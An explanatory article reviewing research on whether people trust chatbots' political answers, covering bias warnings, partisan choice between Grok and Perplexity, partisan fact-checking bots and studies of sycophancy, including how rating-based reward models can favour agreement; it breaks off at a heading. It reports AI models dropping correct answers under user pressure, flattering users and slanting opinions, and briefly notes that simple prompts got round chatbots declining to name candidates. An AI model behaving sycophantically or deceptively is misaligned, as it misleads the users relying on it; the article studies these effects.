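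Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens. The first was blank. The second was a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite companies' efforts to prevent it. The third was a statement that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the participant opposed. The fourth added facts about OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised their party.

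Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation. Agreement fell by an average of 1.20 points without a warning and 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% interval 16% to 40%). The milder partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%, and the general warning made almost no difference. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants reversed their view, either by ending with no agreement with the mistaken belief or by choosing the economists' statement instead. With the strongest warning, 22.1% did.

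People who had seen the strongest warning also thought ChatGPT was less persuasive and were less willing to use it again to challenge their opinions. Their trust in chatbots in general fell too, though only by a tenth of a standard deviation. The conversation still changed their minds a good deal, so most of them can't have treated its arguments as worthless.

### Defence or reasonable caution?

DiGiuseppe and Robison looked in the transcripts for signs of how the warnings worked. Based on a language model's comparisons of pairs of transcripts, participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. They were not clearly more dismissive. If they had simply dismissed the chatbot, they should have put less effort into the conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning best, because people defending their side look for counterarguments.

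Arguing with a model's answer fits motivated reasoning, but it is also a sensible way to deal with a source that may be biased. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. Checking a surprising argument more carefully is reasonable. It becomes a bias if readers find more faults only because they looked harder, and then conclude that the argument was worse than the ones they never checked.

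The size of the effect isn't enough to tell us whether the distrust is motivated, either. In the earlier example, Ann changed her mind about tariffs less than half as much once she allowed a one-in-three chance that the chatbot was slanted, so a Bayesian who took the warning seriously could easily be 28% harder to persuade. If people were defending their side, the warnings should have had a larger effect on strong partisans and on people who were especially hostile to the other party, but the effect was not significantly larger for either group. This is only weak evidence against motive, because the researchers chose their sample size to detect the overall effect, and differences between subgroups are harder to detect.

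The cases where the chatbot argued against its supposed bias are more telling. For example, a Republican who believed in rent control might read that ChatGPT leaned left and then see it argue against rent control. A left-leaning chatbot would be less likely than a neutral one to take that position, so a Bayesian worried only about bias should have found the argument at least as convincing as it would have been without the warning. Yet the researchers report that the warnings still reduced persuasion after accounting for whether participants' mistaken beliefs matched their party's position. This looks more like distrust of a political opponent than a correction for bias.

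There are two reasons for caution about this result. The researchers counted Republicans who think trade deficits are harmful as disagreeing with their party, although Trump has long said the same, so some participants may have been misclassified. Participants could also have taken the warning to mean that ChatGPT's training data was poor in general, which would be a reason to discount anything it said. A better test would randomly assign the chatbot to argue for or against the position its supposed bias favours, using the same warning each time. Reasonable caution about slant should lower trust mainly when the chatbot argues for the favoured position, while hostility to the source should lower it in both cases.

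Whichever explanation is right, the experiment shows that claims of bias can cause distrust. The researchers gave Democrats and Republicans opposite accounts of ChatGPT, using true facts about the same chief executive, and each account made more people think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Without a partisan warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say this, perhaps because they had already heard more such claims. With a warning, the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. Politicians' claims may work differently from a researcher's warning, because listeners also judge the politician. A Democrat who hears Trump call a chatbot woke, for example, might trust it more.

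## Do people choose and believe models that share their politics?

If the accountant decides that his chatbot is dishonest about politics, he could look for one that shares his views, or keep using his current one for tax questions and ignore its answers about tariffs. Politics has a much clearer effect on which chatbot people choose than on whether they believe it. Americans partly sort themselves by party when they pick a chatbot, but in experiments, a chatbot from the other side often changes people's minds nearly as much as one from their own.

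### Who picks which chatbot

Messer (2025), in *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?*, ran three experiments with 513 participants on AI-generated text and images with a political slant. Participants who thought the slant matched their own politics accepted the AI more readily and relied on it more. They were also more willing to give it access to sensitive functions on their phones, and to let AI approve loans or moderate social media. Messer attributes this to people treating the AI as a social actor and taking a match with their own views as a sign of objectivity. Similarly, in Marks and colleagues' experiments, political agreement made a source seem better at judging coloured shapes. But Messer's results are about perceived match, and people who already like an AI may be quicker to see their own views in it.

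The largest record of people choosing between chatbots comes from Elon Musk's social network X, where users can reply to a post and ask either Grok or the chatbot of the search company Perplexity whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, gathered the English-language requests made between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. The paper now has two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. According to Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, the September 2026 version covers 1,555,275 requests, slightly fewer than before, and finds the same partisan split.

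Both chatbots answer on X, so the politics of the site's users can't by itself explain why one attracts Republicans and the other Democrats. Republicans who ask Grok can't count on verdicts that favour their side, because both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Grok's answers didn't strike everyone as conservative, either. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's raters, who didn't know which model they were reading, placed xAI's models second furthest to the left in 2025. Many Republicans may therefore have chosen Grok for its owner and reputation rather than its answers.

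However, the raters may not have seen the same version of Grok as users of X, and xAI was changing the public version during those months. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under its successive system prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right*. By 11 July 2025, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though its answers still leaned left on social issues such as abortion. By 2026, Grok's answers seem to have matched its reputation better. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), it was the only model tested whose default answers didn't get more approval, on average, from liberals than from conservatives.

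People sometimes ask a chatbot to check a post for reasons other than trust in the chatbot. Some tag Grok only to mock whoever wrote the post. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify requests from January and February 2026, and it labeled 24.4% of them as rhetorical or containing no question. A Republican might also ask Grok because he expects other Republicans to accept its answer.

The choice of chatbot can change what a user reads. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called it true and the other called it false. Models can differ far more when researchers make them take sides. In a study of nearly 500 congressional and gubernatorial races, described in IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats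 in 97%. The researchers used the programming interface and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. The consumer versions at first declined the same question, but Tapan Parikh, whose studio ran the study, said simple prompts got round this.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) found that models cited more right-leaning sources when their memory identified the user as a Republican, so some users may get sources that match their politics without picking a partisan model.

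### A choice between two fact-checkers

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news sites and was instructed to adopt a left-leaning outlook, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. The researchers asked 293 American adults to pick one. The menu didn't mention ideology, but it listed some of the outlets each chatbot would use, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

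Among moderates, who had no obvious side to favour, 75.4% chose the left-leaning chatbot, perhaps because they knew or respected its outlets more. Compared with moderates, liberals were 13 percentage points more likely to choose it and conservatives 40 points less likely. Users' politics clearly affected their choices, but more than a third of conservatives still preferred the left-leaning chatbot.

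People who choose a chatbot that shares their politics may still value accuracy over agreement. A conservative who thinks Fox News is more accurate than The Guardian would pick the right-leaning chatbot even if he cared only about the truth. In this case, he would have got slightly less accurate answers, because the right-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 80% to 86% of true headlines, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning one.

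### What the checks did to belief

To test how people respond to a chatbot they might not have picked, He and colleagues had another 412 Americans use both chatbots in random order. In both experiments, participants first rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. The headlines were balanced between true and false and between the parties. A separate group of 356 people had judged which party each headline would help if it were true.

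Participants then asked a chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again. The chatbot had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, cite at least three sources and, where possible, cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes. Participants rated the headlines, not the chatbot, so the changes in their ratings measure belief.

The table shows the average change in trust. Cliff's δ measures the overall shift in ratings as the chance that a randomly chosen later rating is higher than a randomly chosen earlier one, minus the chance that it is lower. Zero means no overall shift, and 1 means every later rating is higher than every earlier one. The table omits the sign.

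| Headline and verdict | Change, both chatbots assigned | Change, one chatbot chosen | Cliff's δ (assigned, chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, labelled true | +0.93 | +1.09 | 0.47, 0.54 |
| False, labelled false | −0.78 | −0.85 | 0.37, 0.41 |
| True, labelled false | −0.96 | −1.02 | 0.37, 0.42 |
| False, labelled true | +0.45 | +0.27 | 0.19, 0.14 |

Correct verdicts moved trust in headlines in the right direction by most of a point or more, among both liberals and conservatives. When a chatbot mistakenly labelled a true headline false, trust fell by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. People were less swayed when a chatbot labelled a false headline true. The chatbots made these errors on their own, probably on harder headlines, so the comparison is rough. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change could come from rating them a second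 time. But that wouldn't explain why trust moved in the wrong direction after wrong verdicts.

An earlier experiment was less encouraging. In *Artificial intelligence is ineffective and potentially harmful for fact checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's fact-checks did not necessarily make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. They point out that ChatGPT had labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true. If people follow a fact-checker's verdicts whether they are right or wrong, how much it helps them is limited by its accuracy.

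### When the chatbot's politics mattered

He and colleagues asked participants to place themselves and each chatbot on a seven-point political scale, and used the gap between the two as the perceived political distance. They measured each headline's distance from the participant in a similar way. In the first experiment, the chatbot's distance had a significant effect only on true headlines, and that effect depended on the headline. Each extra point of distance from the chatbot changed the gain in trust by

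0.099 − 0.051 × *h*,

where *h* is the headline's distance from the participant. If the headline is two points away, the terms almost cancel and the chatbot's politics make no difference. If it is four points away, a chatbot four points from the participant raises trust by about 0.3 points less than a chatbot one point away. That is a third of the average gain of 0.93.

Comparing the ratings themselves gives a similar result. For true headlines far from the participant's politics, trust rose more after a moderately distant chatbot checked them than after a very distant one did (δ = 0.27). For closer headlines, the chatbot's politics made no significant difference. Across all true headlines, trust rose more when the chatbot was designed to match the participant's politics, but the difference was negligible (δ = 0.11).

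A conservative is therefore hardest to convince when a chatbot he sees as left-wing confirms a true headline that helps the Democrats. The accountant was in much the same position when his chatbot told him who paid for the tariffs. Inference could explain this resistance, because a left-wing chatbot might confirm such a headline whether or not it was true. But the results fit that explanation only in part. The same reasoning should make a conservative discount a left-wing chatbot that calls a pro-Republican headline false, and the study by He and colleagues found no such effect for false headlines.

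Failing to convince people of true claims matters. Wack and Warren studied posts that X users had asked Grok to check. Of the posts Grok labelled either true or false, it labelled 51.4% true.

The second experiment is a weak test of political distance because most participants had chosen a chatbot close to their own views. He and colleagues report that trust in false headlines fell less in this experiment when the headline suited the participant's side. But their coefficient for the headline's distance is positive (0.157), which would normally mean the opposite, so this result needs checking.

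Even the first experiment may understate the effect of a strongly partisan chatbot. Participants saw the opposing chatbot as politically further from them than the matching one, but the two sets of ratings overlapped considerably (δ = 0.29). Both chatbots also consulted fact-checking sites and gave correct verdicts most of the time, so the experiment tested slanted sources and wording more than slanted conclusions.

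### When the chatbot has a name

The two chatbots were also new to everyone who used them, whereas people already have opinions about Grok and ChatGPT. Renault and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which AI fact-checks affected the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional ones had in earlier studies. Participants' responses divided along party lines when they knew that a check came from Grok, but not when it came from Perplexity, which has less of a political reputation. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings also worked through ChatGPT's reputation.

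Knowing only that a fact-check came from AI seems to matter less. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still helped readers tell true from false when they knew AI was involved. An AI source may even reduce partisan reactions. In an experiment described by the University of Florida, participants read a false story that blamed a politician, then a correction that cited either human scientists or AI. They showed less partisan bias in judging the correction when the source was AI.

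Other results differ more across political groups. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) reports on an experiment in two countries in which AI fact-checking worked mostly for progressives. The LSE USAPP blog's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) suggests it could also work well for conservatives. Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured, since a Republican could stop sharing a post without changing his mind about it. In Colorado's account, participants rated how believable a post was and whether they would share it, while the LSE experiment was about engagement with posts.

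### Biased models and opinions

Fact-checks concern claims that are true or false, but a model can also shift people's opinions about policy. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The participants did not know that the model might be biased.

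In the first task, participants used the model to learn about two obscure topics, one that conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), and one that liberals tend to support, such as multifamily housing. They rated their opinions on a seven-point scale before and after. On the conservative topics, the liberal model more than doubled the odds of a larger shift to the left, compared with the neutral model, among both Democrats and Republicans (coefficients of −0.85 and −0.79). On the liberal topics, the conservative model roughly quadrupled the odds of a larger shift to the right in both parties (1.44 and 1.42).

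Models that shared the participant's politics had less effect in this task. The conservative model didn't significantly change Republicans' opinions on conservative topics, probably because many already supported them. On liberal topics, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, which moved members of both parties to the left.

In the second task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money between four services. They discussed their plan with the model and then submitted a final version. The table gives the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people who used a model whose politics opposed their own.

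| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight averages moved in the direction of the model's bias, but not every change differed significantly from the change with the neutral model. Education was one area where both groups changed their spending significantly.

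These effects may be smaller on familiar issues. Fisher and colleagues chose obscure topics partly to keep earlier opinions from interfering, and people without firm opinions have less reason to resist. The researchers also used GPT-3.5, an old model, and told it to take a side. However, DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT argue against a belief their participants already held, and many participants still changed their minds.

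More recent research suggests that a model can move opinion without such instructions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) summarises a study in the journal PNAS Nexus, which found that AI-written history summaries subtly shifted readers' social and political opinions, even when the questions were neutral and the summaries factually accurate. Checking such a summary for errors would therefore not reveal its influence.

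### Distrusting a model and being influenced by it

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of the people who used a biased model recognised afterwards that it was biased. The researchers found no significant evidence that noticing the bias protected them, but only about 100 people noticed, so a modest protective effect could have gone undetected. Those who noticed may also have differed from the rest in other ways. DiGiuseppe and Robison's evidence is stronger because they assigned their warnings at random. Even the strongest warning left most of ChatGPT's persuasive effect intact.

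People can suspect a source and still follow it, as Ann did with the chatbot's answer about tariffs, and even an ideal reasoner would do so. A chatbot also gives reasons, which people can judge separately from their source. If the accountant's chatbot quotes a customs figure that he already knows to be right, he has a reason to take the figure seriously whatever he thinks of the company that built the chatbot.

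Bias in what a model emphasises can also be hard to correct for. Fisher and colleagues found that their biased models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but framed the budget differently. The conservative model, for example, emphasised the safety of citizens, while the liberal one emphasised fairness. A participant who recognised the slant might still not know which considerations the model had left out.

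Surveys that ask people whether they trust chatbots therefore don't measure how much chatbots influence them. In the political consultants' survey, for example, 1% of respondents trusted chatbots' political answers, but such answers can affect other people too. Someone may also tell a pollster that he trusts a chatbot on politics but never ask it a political question.

Stated distrust may matter more for whether people ask a chatbot at all. Every participant in the experiments by He and colleagues and by Fisher and colleagues had to talk to one, but Duggan, the Alabama businessman, wouldn't have asked one about the election. His distrust protected him from its political answers, which noticing a bias halfway through a conversation might not have done. Distrust protects people less reliably now that search engines show AI summaries to people who never asked a chatbot anything.

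## Do users mistake agreement for truthfulness?

In experiments where people discussed policy or personal conflicts with a chatbot, they tended to trust it more if it agreed with them than if it challenged them. But in an experiment with factual questions, people lost trust in a chatbot that agreed with whatever they said.

### One model under four sets of instructions

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to change its position only if the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They told a mildly sycophantic version to affirm the user's view before gently raising any concern, and a strongly sycophantic version to agree even if it had doubts. The default version had no added instructions.

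The researchers first ran automated tests on all four versions. In one, the model answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, while a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The table shows the share of questions each version still got right at the end, its score on neutral knowledge questions, and how often it told both people in the same conflict that they weren't in the wrong.

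| Version | Right under pressure | Right on neutral questions | Sided with both people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 53.0% | 19.4% |
| Default | 59.6% | 54.3% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 53.6% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 53.6% | 62.7% |

All four versions did about equally well on the neutral questions, which gave no hint of what the user believed. The instructions therefore changed the model's answers under pressure much more than its ability to find the right answer. If a model abandons a right answer because someone objects, its honesty is in doubt as well as its accuracy, although it may be treating the user's insistence as evidence.

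Even the default version tended to agree with the user. On three sets of opinion questions, it matched the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time, whereas a model that ignored the user's view would match it about half the time. On the set where the default version matched the user's view 72% of the time, the objective version did so 55% of the time.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people in the United States each discuss three proposals with one of the versions: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated their trust in the objective version's information and reasoning at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the default. The gap was about half a point (95% interval 0.25 to 0.78) after adjusting for differences such as participants' initial opinions. Participants were also less satisfied with the objective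 version, and found it less respectful of their views than the other three.

Participants changed their rating of a proposal in about 37% of discussions, with little difference between the objective and default versions. But they became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the default. In a separate study, 198 people used one of the versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the emails improved by similar amounts whichever version they used.

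### Why the lower trust is hard to interpret

The accuracy figures in this research come from automated tests, while the trust ratings come from discussions of policy, where much of the disagreement is about values. No participant rated a false answer as more truthful than a true one. A participant who trusted the objective version less when discussing the four-day week hadn't necessarily misjudged anything.

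The instructions also changed the model's style, not just how much it agreed. The sycophantic versions had to be warm and reassuring, while the objective version had to skip unnecessary praise, answer briefly and admit uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust an answer less when the model sounds unsure or explains itself briefly. Some participants may therefore have rated the objective version lower for its style, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of tone and agreement.

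Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on trust, respect or satisfaction. With only about 50 people per version, the researchers could have missed a small advantage, but if trust rose steadily with agreement, the strongly sycophantic version should have scored well above the default. The default may already have been as agreeable as people wanted, or people may care less about hearing agreement than about not having their views challenged.

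The objective version may also have seemed opposed to the proposals. Its users moved further towards disagreeing with the proposals than people who used the default. A participant who favoured a plastics ban and kept hearing objections to it could have distrusted the chatbot for its apparent politics, much as the accountant did.

### Who seems biased

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked about bias directly in three experiments on more partisan topics, with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a version that affirmed their views, one with a version that questioned those views, and one with a version that had no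 special instructions. A fourth group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

People saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. They also preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose to use them more. They were right that the disagreeing chatbots were biased, since those had instructions to question whatever the user believed, but they missed that the agreeing chatbots took a side just as predictably. A supporter of gun control may see a one-sided case for it as a fair summary of the facts, much as students on both sides saw even-handed news coverage as slanted in Vallone, Ross and Lepper's study.

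This is the best evidence that people confuse agreement with a kind of reliability, though it concerns perceived slant rather than perceived truthfulness. It also makes the slant ratings collected by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall harder to interpret, because their raters read answers to fixed questions. A chatbot that adapts to each user could get low slant ratings from both Democrats and Republicans without giving either group even-handed answers.

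Chatbots that agree with a user usually both validate the user's view and supply facts that support it. In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated these by having some chatbots supply the facts and others only validate the view. The one-sided facts contributed most to making people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation contributed most to their enjoyment of the conversation. Removing the validation from a sycophantic chatbot might therefore make it less pleasant without reducing its influence on opinion.

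A more ordinary degree of sycophancy may do less harm, and people may overrate an agreeable chatbot without making worse decisions for having used it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people made choices in 30 situations drawn from economics and the social sciences. The chatbot advising them was measurably sycophantic, flattering them and mostly raising points for what they were already inclined to do. Yet on average its advice moved them away from their initial leanings, which most of the experts surveyed beforehand had not predicted. One possible reason is that even a list of mostly supporting points can include an objection the user hadn't thought of.

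### Agreement with and without a friendly tone

Cheng, Lee and colleagues varied tone separately from agreement, which Naveed and Fain could not do. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute described on Reddit, in the role of the person other users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the Reddit users. Half of the replies had a warm, human-like style and half a neutral, machine-like one.

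The researchers measured trust in the model's capability and trust in its integrity. These are close to perceived competence and perceived truthfulness, though integrity covers more than telling the truth. Agreement raised trust in capability by 6% to 8% and trust in integrity by 6% to 9% across this experiment and another in which 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of chat. The friendly style alone had no significant effect on either kind of trust, so tone alone probably doesn't explain Naveed and Fain's result.

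When a chatbot took the user's side, trust in its ability and trust in its honesty rose by similar amounts. Unlike the accountant, participants had no long record of the chatbot's skill to go by.

Many participants called models that agreed with them "objective", "fair" or "honest". Participants who discussed their own conflicts with one of these models felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, than those whose chatbot had disapproved. In another experiment, people trusted a reply less if they thought AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much.

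These experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often read "neutral" replies as approval. Without one, it is unclear whether agreement raised trust or criticism lowered it. In Naveed and Fain's discussions, extra agreement did not increase trust, so criticism may matter more.

Most of these conversations also lasted only minutes, so they may not show how people form a habit of using a sycophantic chatbot. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for three weeks in one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They found that sycophantic AI provided emotional support and boosted users' esteem immediately, so people may return to it for reasons unrelated to whether they believe it.

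### When people see through a flatterer

Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, got the opposite result with factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. The 100 participants, from four English-speaking countries, gave a first and a final answer to each of three questions. Between the two answers, they had to consult a chatbot on the first question and could choose whether to consult it on the other two. Half used ordinary ChatGPT and half a version built to agree with them.

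Of the 50 people given ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 given the flattering version. This is a loose measure of trust, since following the flattering version meant keeping one's own guess. But self-reported trust also fell in the flattered group and rose in the other.

Carro wanted to know whether people distrusted the flattery itself or just the errors it led to, so half of each group learned the correct answer after each question. Among the people who used the flattering version, self-reported trust fell significantly only in those who saw the correct answers. Their behaviour differed less, with about 13 of the 25 who saw the answers following the chatbot throughout, compared with 16 of the 25 who didn't. Fifteen of those 16 said its answers were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 blamed its tendency to agree with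 them. Seeing errors probably made people more suspicious, but many became suspicious without seeing any.

Participants could detect flattery because they knew they were guessing. Suppose a participant gives her guess of a month a 20% chance of being right, and thinks her chatbot is equally likely to be accurate or to always agree with her. An accurate chatbot would confirm the guess 20% of the time. After one confirmation, her probability that the chatbot is accurate falls from 0.50 to 0.17, and after three such guesses are confirmed, it is below 0.01. If she is 90% sure of a political claim, an accurate chatbot would usually agree with her too, so one confirmation lowers the probability only to 0.47, and three lower it to 0.42. People are therefore least able to detect flattery on the subjects where they are most confident, which for many people include politics.

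The flattery from Carro's chatbot was also unusually obvious. She calls its agreement highly exaggerated, and she excluded 70 people, partly because the chatbot sometimes failed to flatter as instructed. Many participants recognised that their version was abnormal, and 38% of the flattered group said they would use language models again under different conditions.

*How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, from the University of Florida, describes an experiment that suggests the way a chatbot agrees with users affects how they judge it. Participants discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either kept its position or shifted towards theirs, and either complimented them or didn't. They became sceptical when the chatbot both shifted and complimented them. When it shifted without compliments, they noticed the change much less, and many thought it more authentic. This is consistent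 with Cheng and colleagues' finding that agreement increased users' trust in a chatbot's integrity less when its style was warm.

### How ratings reach the model

Training on people's ratings is a suspected source of sycophancy, and the details of the standard method explain how it could happen. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers raters will choose. It gives each answer a score, *r*, usually on the assumption that the probability of raters preferring answer A to answer B is

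1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

The probability is one half when the scores are equal and rises as A's score increases relative to the other. The developers then adjust the chatbot to make answers with high reward-model scores more likely.

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer agrees with a view the user has stated and the other contradicts it. The user is right in 70 cases. Raters who could check everything would choose the agreeing answer 70 times. Raters who caught only a third of the user's 30 mistakes would choose it 90 times.

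A reward model that can't check the facts either will learn mainly that raters prefer answers that agree with the user. If those answers win 90% of comparisons, the formula gives them a score 2.2 points higher. The chatbot then scores highest by agreeing every time, including in the 10% of cases where raters caught the mistake. Training can turn a frequent preference among raters into nearly constant agreement by the chatbot. Better raters only partly solve this, because answers that win 70% of comparisons still score 0.85 points higher. Removing the advantage requires a reward model that can detect when the user is wrong.

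The best-known evidence on this question is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues. According to Carro, it found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants and showed that human judgements often favour sycophantic answers. Naveed and Fain add that people can prefer an agreeing answer even when it is no more truthful. Those assistants are old, but newer research suggests that users' ratings still have this problem. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), users in a 2026 study also led by Sharma gave higher ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or leading them to act against their values than to conversations with an ordinary helpful assistant.

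Judging by Naveed and Fain's ratings, the incentive to please users might stop short of sycophancy. A company that chose between their versions by user satisfaction would reject the objective one and lose about 22 percentage points of accuracy under pressure, but adopting either sycophantic version would not raise satisfaction further.

Sycophancy can bring users back, but companies also have some reason to avoid obvious flattery. In 2025, after users complained, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT conspicuously sycophantic. Complaints do much less to stop a chatbot from picking facts to suit the user, because the people it misleads don't realize it.

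### Warmth can cost accuracy

A model can also become less accurate without anyone rewarding it for agreement. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) made the answers in 1,617 real conversations warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama, on the rewritten answers and compared each with its original version.

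The warm models made more mistakes on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, with an error rate 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," and to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

The researchers checked several other explanations. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, apart from a drop for the smallest model on one test, so the training hadn't made the models generally less able. They trained two models on the same conversations in a cold style, and these did about as well as the originals or better. Telling a model in its system prompt to be warm also raised errors, but less, and less consistently.

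The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026 under the more cautious title *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Its abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the preprint's average of 7.4, so the size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on the model and the kind of question.

If raters prefer friendly answers, training a model on their choices could make it less accurate, even if every rater tried to ignore whether an answer agreed with them. How much raters reward warmth is less certain. Warmth raised trust modestly in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, but it had no significant effect by itself in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. People may also rate a friendly answer highly because they enjoy it, without trusting it more.

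### Answers that move towards the user's party

These experiments mostly used models that researchers had told or trained to behave in a certain way. The Princeton researchers behind the Algorithms+Elections Project instead used people's own ChatGPT accounts in a preliminary audit. With memory on, ChatGPT's answers shifted slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point slant scale.

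In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that an answer is sycophantic only if the user has given some cue, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer worse, for example by leaving out relevant alternatives. ChatGPT's memory can supply the cue, and the audit found a shift. But it did not test whether the answers got worse, so it does not establish sycophancy under this definition.

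In two of the Princeton examples, turning memory on moved the answer towards the user's party, which made one answer more balanced and the other much less so. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices asked whom to vote for in the Senate race. The AI judges rated the answer 1.5 points towards the Democrats with memory off and neutral with memory on. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate, and the judges gave it the most Democratic rating possible.

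The researchers also report that personalised answers "contain more partisan slant", but their measure shows only that memory changes the slant. The gap between ChatGPT's answers with and without memory was 0.12 standard deviations wider than the gap that appears anyway when it answers the same question twice. That change could be towards neutrality, as it was for the Ohio voter.

The judges found that only two of 576 answers to questions about how to vote recommended a particular candidate, both with memory on. The average shift is also far smaller than the differences between the chatbots in the experiments on trust, and the audit didn't ask users how truthful they found the answers. If ChatGPT's memory makes people trust it more, it probably does so by changing which points an answer emphasises, and users are much less likely to notice this than compliments.

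## How can a test separate accuracy from agreement?

A test that counts how often people call chatbots' answers truthful can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose users call answers truthful at the following hypothetical rates.

| Answer | Agrees with the user | Disagrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong | 60% | 20% |

Model A is correct 90% of the time and agrees with its users half the time. Model B is correct only 70% of the time but agrees with its users 90% of the time. If correctness and agreement are independent, 45% of Model A's answers are correct and agree, 45% are correct and disagree, and its wrong answers split into 5% that agree and 5% that disagree. Its rating is

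0.45 × 80 + 0.45 × 50 + 0.05 × 60 + 0.05 × 20 = 62.5%.

The same calculation gives Model B 70.7%, so the ratings favour the model that makes three times as many mistakes.

These users do care about accuracy. Cutting Model A's accuracy to 70% would lower its rating by 5 points, but raising its agreement to 90% would then add 13.2 points. We also can't infer a model's accuracy from its rating alone, because a model that was correct only half the time would also score 62.5% if it agreed with its users 79% of the time.

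### Crossing correctness with agreement

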